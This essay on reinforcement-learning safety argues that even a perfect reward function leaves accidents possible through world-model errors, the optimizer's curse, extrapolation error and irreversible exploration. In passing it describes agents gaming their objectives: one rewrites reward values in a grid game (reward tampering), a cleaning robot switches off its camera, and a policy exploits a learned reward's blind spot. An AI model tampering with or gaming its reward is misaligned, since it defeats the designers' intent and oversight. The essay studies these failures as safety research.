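# Whether a perfect reward function is enough for safe behaviour

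## What a perfect reward function settles and what it leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system learns to act in ways that maximize its total numerical reward. Each reward grades the result of what the system did. Much of the safety research on these systems is about the reward function, the rule that assigns the grades. When designers leave out something they care about, the system follows the rule as written, at the expense of whatever they left out. Even a reward function without gaps may not make the system safe, because it grades results, and the system has to choose its actions before those results occur.

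### Agent, reward, value and world model

A household robot might have to carry a box across a living room, where the shorter of two routes runs past a vase on a small table. The vase is a common example in this literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it in a survey of how machine learning systems cause accidents.

The robot is the agent, a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward. Everything else is its environment. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts even a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, along with the computation of the reward, because the agent cannot change any of these at will. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the room and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and is in a new state.

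The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action, given what it has seen so far. The reward function is the rule that gives a number to each outcome, for instance a positive number when the box arrives and a negative one when the vase breaks. What the agent tries to make large is the long-run total, which goes by the name of value:

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

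Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, which makes later reward count for less. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs seventeen. This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach the reward sooner.

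The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen under the policy, with each possibility weighted by its probability in the real environment. Murphy notes that these probabilities are usually unknown. The agent therefore has to substitute its world model, meaning its beliefs about which outcomes follow from which actions.

Not every agent has an explicit model of its environment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists the model as an optional component and distinguishes model-based algorithms from model-free ones, which find good policies by trial and error without learning how the environment works. A model-free robot might store only an estimate of how much reward tends to follow each action. That estimate is still a kind of prediction, but it predicts total reward and not the events that lead to it.

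### What "perfect" means

A perfect reward function scores every outcome exactly as its designers would if they fully understood that outcome. Nobody has one. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan recalls that researchers used to pretend that a reward function "falls from the sky", already perfect, and says the field has since moved to learning the reward from human feedback. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify. The perfect reward function is therefore a thought experiment, in which we assume the reward is right and ask which problems remain.

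A perfect reward function scores outcomes, not camera images. In Murphy's example, a robot's view of a door may match many places in a building. Similarly, its view of a tidy room may be the same whether or not there is a fire in the kitchen. A rule that graded only the image would have to give both cases the same score, so it could not be perfect in the sense meant here.

The reward function also has to stay in force. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward from the reward an agent observes, and shows how an agent can make them differ. In one of the paper's small grid games, the agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone, but two tiles on the board control how much each object counts. An optimal agent of the standard kind sets both values to +1 and then collects everything. This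 is a serious problem, but it is separate from the argument examined here, which assumes that the reward function stays correct and the agent doesn't tamper with it.

A perfect reward function can inform an agent's choices in two ways. A standard agent receives its reward after it acts, so a robot that breaks a vase gets an accurate, terrible score too late to save that vase. Another kind of agent holds the reward function itself and applies it to outcomes it predicts. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2007 that agents should use their current reward function to evaluate simulated futures, in order to remove the motive for tampering. This design makes the most of a perfect reward function because the robot can calculate exactly how bad a broken vase would be before it moves.

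However, the robot applies the reward function only to outcomes that its world model produces. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the short route is worth 6 in total and the long route 3, leaving the vase aside. An intact vase is worth 1 per step to the household. With $\gamma = 0.99$, losing it permanently reduces the total reward by $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. If the robot's world model gives the vase a probability $q$ of breaking on the short route, the robot values that route at $6 - 100q$ and prefers it whenever $q$ is below 0.03.

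Suppose a floorboard under one leg of the table is loose. The robot has never crossed that board with a load, and its world model puts the chance of an accident at one in a thousand. It therefore values the route past the table at 5.9, compared with 3 for the other route, and goes past the table. If the real chance is one in five, that route is worth −14. The robot then chose badly because its world model underestimated the risk, even though every number in the reward function was right, including the penalty of 100 for an accident.

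Everitt and colleagues represent an agent's ignorance with two hidden parameters, one for how the state of the world changes and one for the reward function. Giving the agent a perfect reward function fixes the second parameter but gives it no information about the first. Under the standard advice to designers, too, the reward should communicate what they want, and the agent's knowledge of how the world works has to come from elsewhere. Sutton and Barto warn against using the reward to convey how to reach a goal. For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose.

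### Two kinds of side effect

A side effect is a change that an action causes but that is not part of the task. The vase can break as a side effect in two different ways, which are easy to confuse.

In Amodei and colleagues' version, the vase stands in the robot's path and the robot is rewarded only for moving the box. Even if the robot predicts the crash, nothing in its reward counts against it, so it will knock over the vase to save even a little time. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or the electrical sockets, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. A perfect reward function solves this problem because it already contains the right penalty for everything the robot can foresee.

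In the loose floorboard example, the reward function penalizes the side effect, but the agent does not foresee it. The agent's world model gives that effect no probability, or far too little, when the agent acts. Improving the reward function would not help, because it is already perfect.

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) make the same distinction in their survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They write that negative side effects can occur even when an agent's objective matches what its users want, because the agent's knowledge is incomplete or because it meets situations unlike those it was trained on (distribution shift). Their example is a group of self-driving cars in Boston that stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The cars had instructions not to run into obstacles, as everyone wanted, but they lacked the knowledge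 that edging forward startles birds. Engineers later added that knowledge and left the objective unchanged. This is only an anecdote, and the harm was a delay caused by too much caution, but it clearly shows that a gap in an agent's world model can cause a failure even when its objective is sound.

In less clear cases, it helps to keep the agent's beliefs as they were, swap in a perfect reward function, and ask whether it would have acted differently. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it mistook the hair for dust. Even an enormous penalty for hurting sleepers would have changed nothing as long as the machine made that mistake. They also describe a car that drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians. A better reward function is enough if the car predicts the splash. If it has no notion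 of splashing, it also needs better predictions, because with the new reward alone it would still soak pedestrians, and the side effect would be unforeseen rather than ignored. They attribute the puddle case to the limited scope of the agent's "model", a word that there covers penalties as well as predictions.

The survey gives three reasons why an agent may not know the bad side effects of its actions in advance: they are inherently hard to identify, the agent may be used in a different environment from the one it was trained in, and people's preferences are hard to learn or write down. A perfect reward function solves the third problem but not the first two.

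A safe agent can still have side effects. If every road to the destination has puddles, someone may get splashed, and a perfect reward function would sometimes rank making the trip above avoiding the splash. The failures that matter here are those in which the agent never considered the harm, or gave it a small fraction of its real probability.

### Where the problem sits among accident risks

Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where in the design process they originate, and their classification is still useful. In one category, the designer specifies the wrong objective, so that maximising it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Examples include the robot that knocks over the vase and a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

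Alternatively, the designer may have the right objective, or at least a way of evaluating it, that is impractical to use often. A cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and keep stray phones. A person could settle every doubtful item, but the robot can't ask about each one, so it has to extrapolate from a few verdicts and may do so badly. Strictly, a perfect reward function removes this problem only if the agent can consult it freely, since perfect scores may still be hard to obtain. The strong version of the assumption meets this condition, because the robot holds the function and can apply it at will.

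A perfect reward function leaves open a third source of accidents, in which an agent pursues the correct objective with poor beliefs. In the paper's description, the agent would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, but something bad happens because its data were insufficient or badly chosen, or its model was too crude. The paper places two research problems in this category. The first is exploration, which means taking an action in order to learn what it does. The cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The second is distribution shift. A robot that has only worked in places without animals might meet an office pet and try to wash it with soap. A similar-looking possibility is that training on a correct reward produces a policy with some other goal, but that failure lies in the agent's goal rather than its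 predictions.

### What counts as harm

"Not safe" could mean anything from minor damage to catastrophe, so the argument needs a way to measure how bad an outcome is. Reinforcement learning usually measures an agent against the best achievable value, but this is a poor measure of safety because an agent can fall well short of the best and still leave everyone better off.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two other reference points. Baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below it is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below baseline, as they remark, and that is hardly a catastrophe, so they need a second point to show how far down things have gone. They call it orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$: the value of a course of events that has nothing to do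 with human preferences. Formally, the sequence of states is independent of the true reward function and comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program describes. Performance $V$ is then $\eta$-catastrophic, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

At $\eta = 0$ the agent has done no better than if it had been absent, and at $\eta = 1$ it has reduced the world to something no better than an arbitrary arrangement of its parts.

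The paper calculates the baseline and orthogonal values for a toy world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares in which reward is high near one square and low near another. Human effort has already brought the state close to the good square and continues to move it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the favourable starting state and 3.7 from the improvement still to come. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with an expected value of 3.9, halfway between the two, would be 0.5-catastrophic. A more intuitive example uses the computer game Minecraft, with a world of a billion cells and 440 kinds of block. Filling the cells at random would destroy a city that players spent years building. The result would still be much better than the worst possible city, which in the paper's example is one where every building looks like a giant spider and the designer has a phobia of them.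 The paper therefore does not measure from the worst case, because an agent that means no harm should not have to do as badly as a malicious one to count as catastrophic.

The definition was written with misspecified objectives in mind. The companion paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, attributes catastrophe to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence", and under the conditions of its theorems simple or random behaviour is safe. The agent in the living room has the opposite problem, because its reward function is correct but its world model is faulty. The definition still applies, since its inequality depends only on how well things go by the true reward, whatever the cause. The probabilities in the inequality express the designer's uncertainty, not the agent's, so the faulty world model is part of what is being evaluated.

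$V$ is an average over possible outcomes, taken before the event, so a high $V$ does not rule out a rare disaster. In the grid world, a design that yields 9 with probability 0.99 and destroys everything with probability 0.01 has an expected value of 8.91. This is well above baseline, so the design does not count as detrimental. But someone who asks whether an agent "can still do serious harm" is usually asking about that one case in a hundred. It makes sense to use the two reference values to grade particular outcomes as well as averages, though this goes beyond the strict definition.

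Unforeseen effects are worrying because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves or, as with the oxygen in the air, evolved to suit their surroundings. Amodei and colleagues conclude that a random change is therefore more likely to be very bad than very good. How bad the change is depends on how much a single action can alter. Marklund and colleagues observe that a player who presses keys at random in Minecraft barely affects the world, while random actions might wreck some other environment.

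### The argument, step by step

In the third premise below, a novel action is an action or sequence of actions whose results the agent has not observed in similar circumstances.

1. A reward function scores outcomes.
2. An agent chooses its actions by the outcomes, or the totals of reward, that it predicts.
3. Predictions about novel actions are unreliable.
4. Some outcomes are irreversible.
5. So a correct reward function does not guarantee safe behaviour.

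The first premise is true by definition. The second holds for anything that maximises expected value, although, as already noted, model-free agents make their predictions implicitly.

The living room example shows why the fourth is needed. Suppose someone replaces the broken vase after ten steps, at no cost. The loss is then about 9.6 instead of 100. Even with a one-in-five chance of an accident, the short route is worth about 4.1, more than the long route's 3. The robot's world model is just as wrong as before, but its choice is now right. It would also learn about the floorboard and do better next time. Mistakes become dangerous when the agent can fall into a trap, a state from which no later action can recover the lost value.

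The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is an empirical claim and a matter of degree. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that a perfect description of an open-ended environment is generally infeasible, however much data and design work go into it. That is plausible, but it shows only that some errors will remain, and an agent can be ignorant of a great deal and still recognize the danger. In a counterexample from Amodei and colleagues themselves, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to see that the book is safer.

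The premises also don't imply that an accident will happen, because the agent must still take the novel action, and an agent that kept to familiar actions would not. Exploration is the obvious reason it might (there is a theorem about how much harm this can do), but a maximiser may also take an untried action because its world model predicts a good outcome. The conclusion still holds, because it is only that a perfect reward function does not guarantee safe behaviour, and it includes no estimate of how often things go wrong.

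The opposing claim is that an agent with a perfect reward function causes unforeseen harm only because it isn't capable enough. On this view, a sufficiently capable agent predicts well, recognises where its knowledge runs out, and has every reason to take care there because its reward function is perfect. If that is right, unforeseen harm will disappear as agents become more capable, and the reward function is the only part that designers have to get exactly right.

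## How maximising a correct reward favours actions whose harms are underestimated

A perfect reward function doesn't remove an agent's prediction errors, and these errors affect which plan it chooses. A maximising agent picks the plan with the highest estimated reward, and a plan can rank highest because it is good or because the agent's world model omits something bad about it. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is to pick one of these mistakes.

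### Reward error and model error

Errors in a reward function can have the same effect. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarises a 2025 conference paper about systems that learn a reward function from examples and then train a policy to maximise it. The learned function can be accurate on almost all of its training examples and still badly overrate something rare. In the post's example, a chatbot's learned reward penalises harmful answers to dangerous questions, but the training data contain hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. If the learned reward mistakenly scores that style highly, its average error barely changes, but a policy that maximises it may learn to give exactly those answers. The paper proves that many realistic datasets allow this kind of failure.

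A perfect reward function would prevent this by giving the emoji answer the low score it deserves, but it would not help with a similar error in a world model, such as the robot's mistake about the loose floorboard.

### How small prediction errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's predicted value can be from its real value when the world model is slightly wrong. It measures prediction errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its real probability. On the robot's short route, the predicted chance of an accident was 0.001 and the real chance was 0.2. If the only outcomes are an accident and no accident, the distance is 0.199.

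Suppose the model's prediction is never off by more than $e$, whatever the state and action, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and $R$. If $V_\pi$ is the real value of a policy and $\hat V_\pi$ is its value according to the model, then

$$|V_\pi - \hat V_\pi| \leq \frac{\gamma e R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Kearns and Singh proved the original lemma in 2002. Their version limits the error in each transition probability and leaves the constants unspecified. The constant here comes from Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), adjusted because that paper measures distance as twice the total variation.

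With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the bound is 99. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100, so every policy has a value between 0 and 100. The bound therefore rules out almost no values for a policy, even when the model misplaces only 1% of the probability at each step.

The bound is so large partly because a model that predicts the wrong next state may be wrong about all later reward, which is worth up to $R/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 here. The model also has many chances to go wrong, since a discount factor of 0.99 makes roughly the next 100 steps matter. Multiplying 0.01 by both factors of 100 gives 100. The bound also includes a factor of $\gamma$ because a wrong prediction only affects rewards from the next step on.

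Lobel and Parr show that this reasoning overstates the error because it counts some of the same probability more than once. It adds up the 1% errors as if the model had misplaced all the probability after 100 steps, but at least $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, is still in the right place. Their corrected bound for these numbers is about 49.7, and it is the best possible, because they construct a world with two states in which the error is exactly that large. So a 1% error per step can still produce an error of about half the range, which is a better guarantee than the classic lemma gives but still a very poor one.

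Their formula also covers errors in the reward. If the predictions are exact and the reward is off by 0.01 at every step, the value is off by at most 1 out of 100, because these errors add up but don't change what happens next. By this measure, perfecting a nearly correct reward function helps far less than perfecting an equally accurate world model. But real reward functions can be off by far more than 1%. For example, one that leaves out the vase is missing the entire penalty.

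Misjudging one policy does no harm unless it changes what the agent does. Lobel and Parr prove that an agent that picks the policy that is best in its model loses at most twice the value error compared with the policy that is best in reality. With an error of 49.7, that limit is 99.5 out of 100. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) proves a similar limit for policies optimised in a faulty simulator, which lose at most twice the largest gap between simulated and real value.

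A choice between two plans shows how the loss can get this large. One plan keeps the living room in good order permanently and is worth 100. The other ruins it permanently and is worth 0. The agent's model wrongly gives the good plan a 1% chance per step of permanent ruin, so the plan appears to be worth 50.3. It also wrongly gives the ruined room a 1% chance per step of permanent and complete repair, so the bad plan appears to be worth 49.7. The agent still chooses the good plan. If both errors are 1.02% instead, the estimates become 49.8 and 50.2, and the agent ruins the room. The reward function is correct in both cases, but the agent fails to recognise a trap because its model predicts that the damage will probably be repaired.

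This is a worst case that requires two errors in opposite directions. But the lemma also relies on a favourable assumption, that the model is nearly right about every action in every state. Kearns and Singh applied it only to "known" states, in which the agent has already tried every action many times. Under their formula, halving the error allowed in the value requires sixteen times as many tries. The lemma gives no useful limit for a novel action, because the agent has never tried it.

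*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the bound that doesn't need the model to be accurate everywhere. Its constant is twice as large, but it uses the average prediction error over the states and actions that the policy would visit according to the model. An agent can therefore predict its past experience very well and still be badly wrong about a plan that leads somewhere else. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) addresses this by training the model for the policies that will rely on it. Since Lobel and Parr have shown how far analysis can tighten the bound, the paper argues that further improvement must come from the model's training objective.

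### The optimizer's curse

The simulation lemma does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an agent tends to be disappointed when it picks the plan with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value. Even if no estimate is biased on its own, the highest one is more likely to be too high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a familiar plan it knows is worth 10 and 100 novel plans that are all really worth 0. It predicts the value of each novel plan with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. A typical novel plan looks worthless, but the best-looking of the 100 appears to be worth about 12.5 on average, and it looks better than the familiar plan 90% of the time. The agent therefore chooses a worthless plan 90% of the time and gets an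 average of 1, when it could have had 10 for certain.

The result depends heavily on how many plans the agent considers:

| Novel plans considered | Apparent value of the best one, on average | Chance that it beats the familiar plan | Average real value of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 9.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 21% | 7.9 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 90% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | almost 100% | 0.0 |

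The agent predicts equally well in every row, and its reward function is equally correct. It does worse in the lower rows only because it searches more.

The errors can lie entirely in the agent's predictions of harm. Suppose that each novel plan brings a guaranteed benefit of 20 and a 20% chance of an accident that does 100 of harm, so that the plan is worth 0 overall. The agent knows both amounts exactly, but its estimates of the chance of an accident have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Its value estimates then have the same errors as before. The agent chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, which is the one whose danger it underestimates most. On average, it puts that plan's chance of an accident at about 7.5% instead of 20%, so the plan appears to be worth 12.5.

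The curse is weaker when the options differ in real value. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives revised figures for a choice among three options, with values measured in standard deviations of the estimation error. When all three have the same real value, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If the gap between their real values is 1, the average shortfall drops to 0.54 and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of 2, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave shortfalls of only 0.22 and 0.05 for those two gaps, so the curse weakens more slowly than first reported.

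The effect is also weaker when the errors are not independent. If half the variance in the 100 estimates came from an error common to all of them, the best-looking novel plan would appear to be worth about 8.9 on average, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change how the novel plans rank against each other. But a shared error can still make all the novel plans look better than the familiar one.

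### Whether a Bayesian agent escapes the curse

The standard reply is that the agent in this example is bad at statistics. It treats 12.5 as its best guess even though it knows that its estimates are noisy and that this one is the highest of a hundred. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a set of beliefs about how good such plans usually are, and combines it with each estimate. If the prior has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimation error has standard deviation $\sigma$, a raw estimate $x$ becomes

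$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(x - m)$$

Suppose the agent believes that the real values of novel plans are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5. Its estimation errors have the same standard deviation, so it halves each estimate. The estimate of 12.5 becomes about 6.3, and the agent chooses the familiar plan. A novel plan would need a raw estimate above 20 to be chosen instead, and the chance that any of the 100 reaches that is about 0.3%.

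Smith and Winkler recommend this remedy, and it works whenever the prior is correct. When such an agent estimates a plan's value at 8, the plan's real value is 8 on average. This holds even for the plan that looked best, because the agent took all the estimates into account before it arrived at 8. A particular plan may still turn out worse than the agent estimated.

A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example. Ten boxes hold gold coins. The first is correctly labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who picks the box with the highest label, 60, gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the first box.

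A careful chooser could avoid this mistake without knowing in advance how many coins such boxes usually hold, by estimating the prior from the group of options itself. The nine noisy labels average 48.6, and their spread is only slightly larger than the dice alone would produce. This suggests that the boxes differ very little, so the best guess for the box marked 60 is about 49.4, and the chooser should take the 50. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, the usual name for models of this kind.

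This is easy with the boxes because the chooser knows exactly how the errors arose. An agent that considers novel actions has to work out for itself how its errors arise, and it can get this wrong in several ways.

The agent may misjudge how good novel plans tend to be. If the agent in the earlier example believes that they average 10, like the familiar plan, it lowers the estimate of 12.5 only to 11.3. It then picks a novel plan whenever one has a raw estimate above 10, which is still 90% of the time, so the correction lowers its expectations without changing its choice.

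The agent may also overestimate its own accuracy. The 100 raw estimates have a standard deviation of about 5, all of it error. If the agent assumes its error is only 1, it attributes most of that spread to real differences between the plans and reduces the estimate of 12.5 only to 12.0. It still chooses a novel plan about 85% of the time. Judging its own accuracy is especially difficult here because the agent has no record of predictions about comparable actions to check against.

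Finally, all the estimates may omit the same hazard. If every novel route crosses loose floorboards and the agent has never come across one, its estimates for those routes are all too high by a similar amount. Comparing the routes won't reveal the problem, because the shared error looks like a real benefit of taking new routes. A Bayesian agent can account for a danger correctly only if its prior gives that danger a reasonable probability, so it can't do this for unforeseen side effects.

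I think the reply refutes the claim that maximisation must go wrong, since an agent with correct beliefs about its own errors doesn't suffer from the optimiser's curse. But the agent then needs accurate beliefs about where its world model fails, instead of an accurate world model. This requirement is weaker, because an agent can know that it is ignorant without knowing what it is missing, but a perfect reward function doesn't ensure that the agent meets either requirement.

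### Agents that learn from fixed data

Experiments from 2018 and 2019 found the same pattern in trained agents. The tasks were small simulations, so the results are better evidence of how the failure works than of how often it happens in current systems.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained agents only on recorded experience, without letting them try actions themselves. One task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The researchers left the environment's reward function unmodified, so every recorded reward was correct for the task. The learning algorithm, DDPG, trains two neural networks. The "critic" estimates the total reward that will follow an action, and the "actor" learns to choose actions with high estimates.

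In one experiment, two agents learned simultaneously from identical data for a million steps. The first controlled the robot and produced the data, while the second only received a copy. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's remained stable. When the first agent overrated an action, it tried the action and the resulting data corrected the estimate. The second agent's mistaken preferences never affected what the robot did, so the data never corrected them.

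Another dataset contained a million steps from an expert agent. The new agent could have done well by copying the expert, but it soon learned to prefer actions that the expert had not taken, because the critic overrated them. In a third experiment, the data came from an agent whose actions included a lot of random noise, which made the dataset much more varied. The value estimates were still highly unstable, and the new agent performed worse as a result.

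Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause extrapolation error, meaning that the critic gives unrealistic values to combinations of states and actions that are missing from the data. These errors need not be positive on average, but the optimizer's curse recurs at every step of training because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, and so it selects those with positive errors. The critic then uses the values of those actions to update its other estimates.

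To test this explanation, the researchers built an agent, BCQ, that mostly restricts itself to actions resembling those in the data. With the same kind of data and the same rewards, its value estimates were stable, and in every task it matched or outperformed the policy that had produced the data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar results on Atari video games, where a version of BCQ outperformed existing algorithms, which did worse than the policy that had generated their data.

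These agents received correct rewards for recorded actions but could not look up the reward for an unrecorded outcome. They therefore lacked a perfect reward function in the strong sense, and some of their errors may have been about rewards. Fujimoto and colleagues separate errors about rewards from errors about transitions in a simpler setting with a finite number of states. There, a policy's estimated value is exactly right for every possible reward function only if the data give the right transition probabilities for every state and action the policy reaches. An agent with the correct reward function would therefore still need accurate predictions for the actions it prefers.

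### Planners that exploit a learned model

An agent with an explicit world model can go wrong in a similar way. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward for some odd movement, a policy trained inside the model will learn that movement. Researchers call this model exploitation, and several papers from 2017 and 2018 identified it as a major problem.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) looked for signs that a policy was exploiting errors in its model and, to their surprise, did not find them. Their agent, MBPO, learned a model of Hopper and other simulated robots and used the model's predictions to train its policy. When they ran a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the actual task, the returns were highly correlated. Across all their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would have led to overestimates. On a four-legged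 robot task, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as a leading model-free algorithm did after 3 million.

This is good evidence that exploitation is avoidable. It also shows how far worst-case bounds can be from practice, since the researchers' initial bound, taken literally, implied that the agent should never use its model. But MBPO limited how much it relied on the model. It used several models instead of one, and its simulated runs were short and began from states the agent had really visited. The best schedule for Hopper lengthened these runs from 1 step to 15. Runs of 200 steps were fairly accurate but gave worse results, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

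Janner and colleagues also measured how the model's error changed as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error increased, but more slowly when the model had more training data. This supports the view that better-informed agents have less trouble with unfamiliar behaviour, at least when it is close to what they have already seen.

A fixed limit on the length of simulated runs is a crude safeguard, because a model may be reliable for hundreds of steps in one region and only a few in another. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead estimates where the model is accurate enough and ends a simulated run when it leaves that region. Beyond it, the risk that the agent will exploit the model's errors outweighs the benefit of a longer run. The method depends on the agent recognising where its model is unreliable, as the Bayesian agent also had to.

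MBPO had another advantage over the agents that learned from fixed data. It kept acting in the task and retraining its model on the results, so it could correct its estimate of an overrated action by trying it. In Hopper, trying a bad action does little harm, because a robot that falls over can start again.

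## Finding out what an action does by trying it

Like the simulated robots, an agent in a real living room can correct its estimates by trying actions, but it may not learn that an action is disastrous until it has caused the disaster.

An agent can't just refuse to experiment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use a small example with two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time. Suppose an agent tries each action once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average so far. In one case out of nine, the better action fails on its only trial and the worse one succeeds. The better action's average then stays at 0 while the worse one's stays above 0, so the agent picks the worse action forever and could discover the error only by exploring.

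### What random trials cost

The simplest way to explore is to act at random a small part of the time and otherwise take the action that looks best. Researchers call this $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a random choice.

Suppose an agent has four actions, one of them fatal, and picks at random 1% of the time. Its chance of dying at each step is $0.01 \times \tfrac14 = 0.25\%$. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is $0.9975^{1000}$, or about 8%. Half of such agents die within 277 steps.

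A perfect reward function doesn't change these numbers, because even if it gives death the lowest possible score, a random choice doesn't depend on scores. Designers can remove actions they know are fatal from the random draw, but not a novel action whose effects nobody has foreseen.

An average can hide this, just as a high expected value can hide a rare disaster. If a living agent collects 1 per step and a dead one collects 0, the average over many agents at step 1,000 is 0.08, but every agent eventually dies and collects 0 from then on. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that an average over many runs may reveal little about how one agent fares over a single long run, and the single run matters more once the agent is in use.

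### The assumption that mistakes are never permanent

Most theory about exploration rules out fatal actions by assuming that the environment is ergodic. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) informally describe this as assuming that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." An agent in an ergodic environment can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so there are no traps.

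Exploration is easy if the environment is assumed to be ergodic. As *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, a policy that gives every action some probability will eventually visit every state of an ergodic environment. More efficient methods steer the agent towards whatever it knows least about. One of them, R-MAX, gives a bonus equal to the largest possible reward for every transition the agent doesn't yet know well. This works as long as the agent can always come back from wherever the bonus leads it.

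Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A robot helicopter learning to fly, for example, can't recover by itself after a crash. Most physical systems, they write, would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. A human beginner instead lifts the helicopter just off the ground and puts it down again, and for a while stays low enough that switching off the engine is still safe.

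Theorists often simplify a problem and then find that their solution nearly works in the real one. An algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise usually does only slightly worse when the noise has another shape. Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity is more dangerous because it leaves catastrophic failure out of the problem.

Some results, such as those in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), assume only that an agent can recover from its mistakes by switching to the best policy, but even this weaker assumption doesn't hold for the broken helicopter.

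### An irreversible first choice

Marcus Hutter's HeavenHell example, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, shows why some such assumption is necessary. An agent's first action, 0 or 1, determines all its later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and the other to "hell", where every reward is 0. The two possible environments differ only in which action leads where.

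Regret, the usual measure of how well an agent learns, is the total reward the best policy would have collected minus the total the agent collects. Researchers say an agent learns an environment if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent starts with action 1, and let it run for $m$ steps. If action 1 leads to heaven, its expected regret is $(1-p)m$. If action 1 leads to hell, its expected regret is $pm$. At least one of these is $m/2$ or more for any $p$, so in at least one of the two environments the average regret per step stays at or above $1/2$ however long the agent runs. Greater intelligence would not help, because nothing the agent observes before its first action indicates which environment it is in.

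A perfect reward function would not help either, because it scores heaven and hell correctly without telling the agent which action leads where.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar pair of mirrored environments and describes how theorists usually get around the problem. Some assume there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either return the agent to its starting state after each one or treat its earlier mistakes as given when they measure regret. If earlier mistakes are treated as given, an agent that fell into a trap in the first episode incurs no regret in the second, because the best policy would be stuck too. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to achieve low regret in this sense, across a sufficiently general class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

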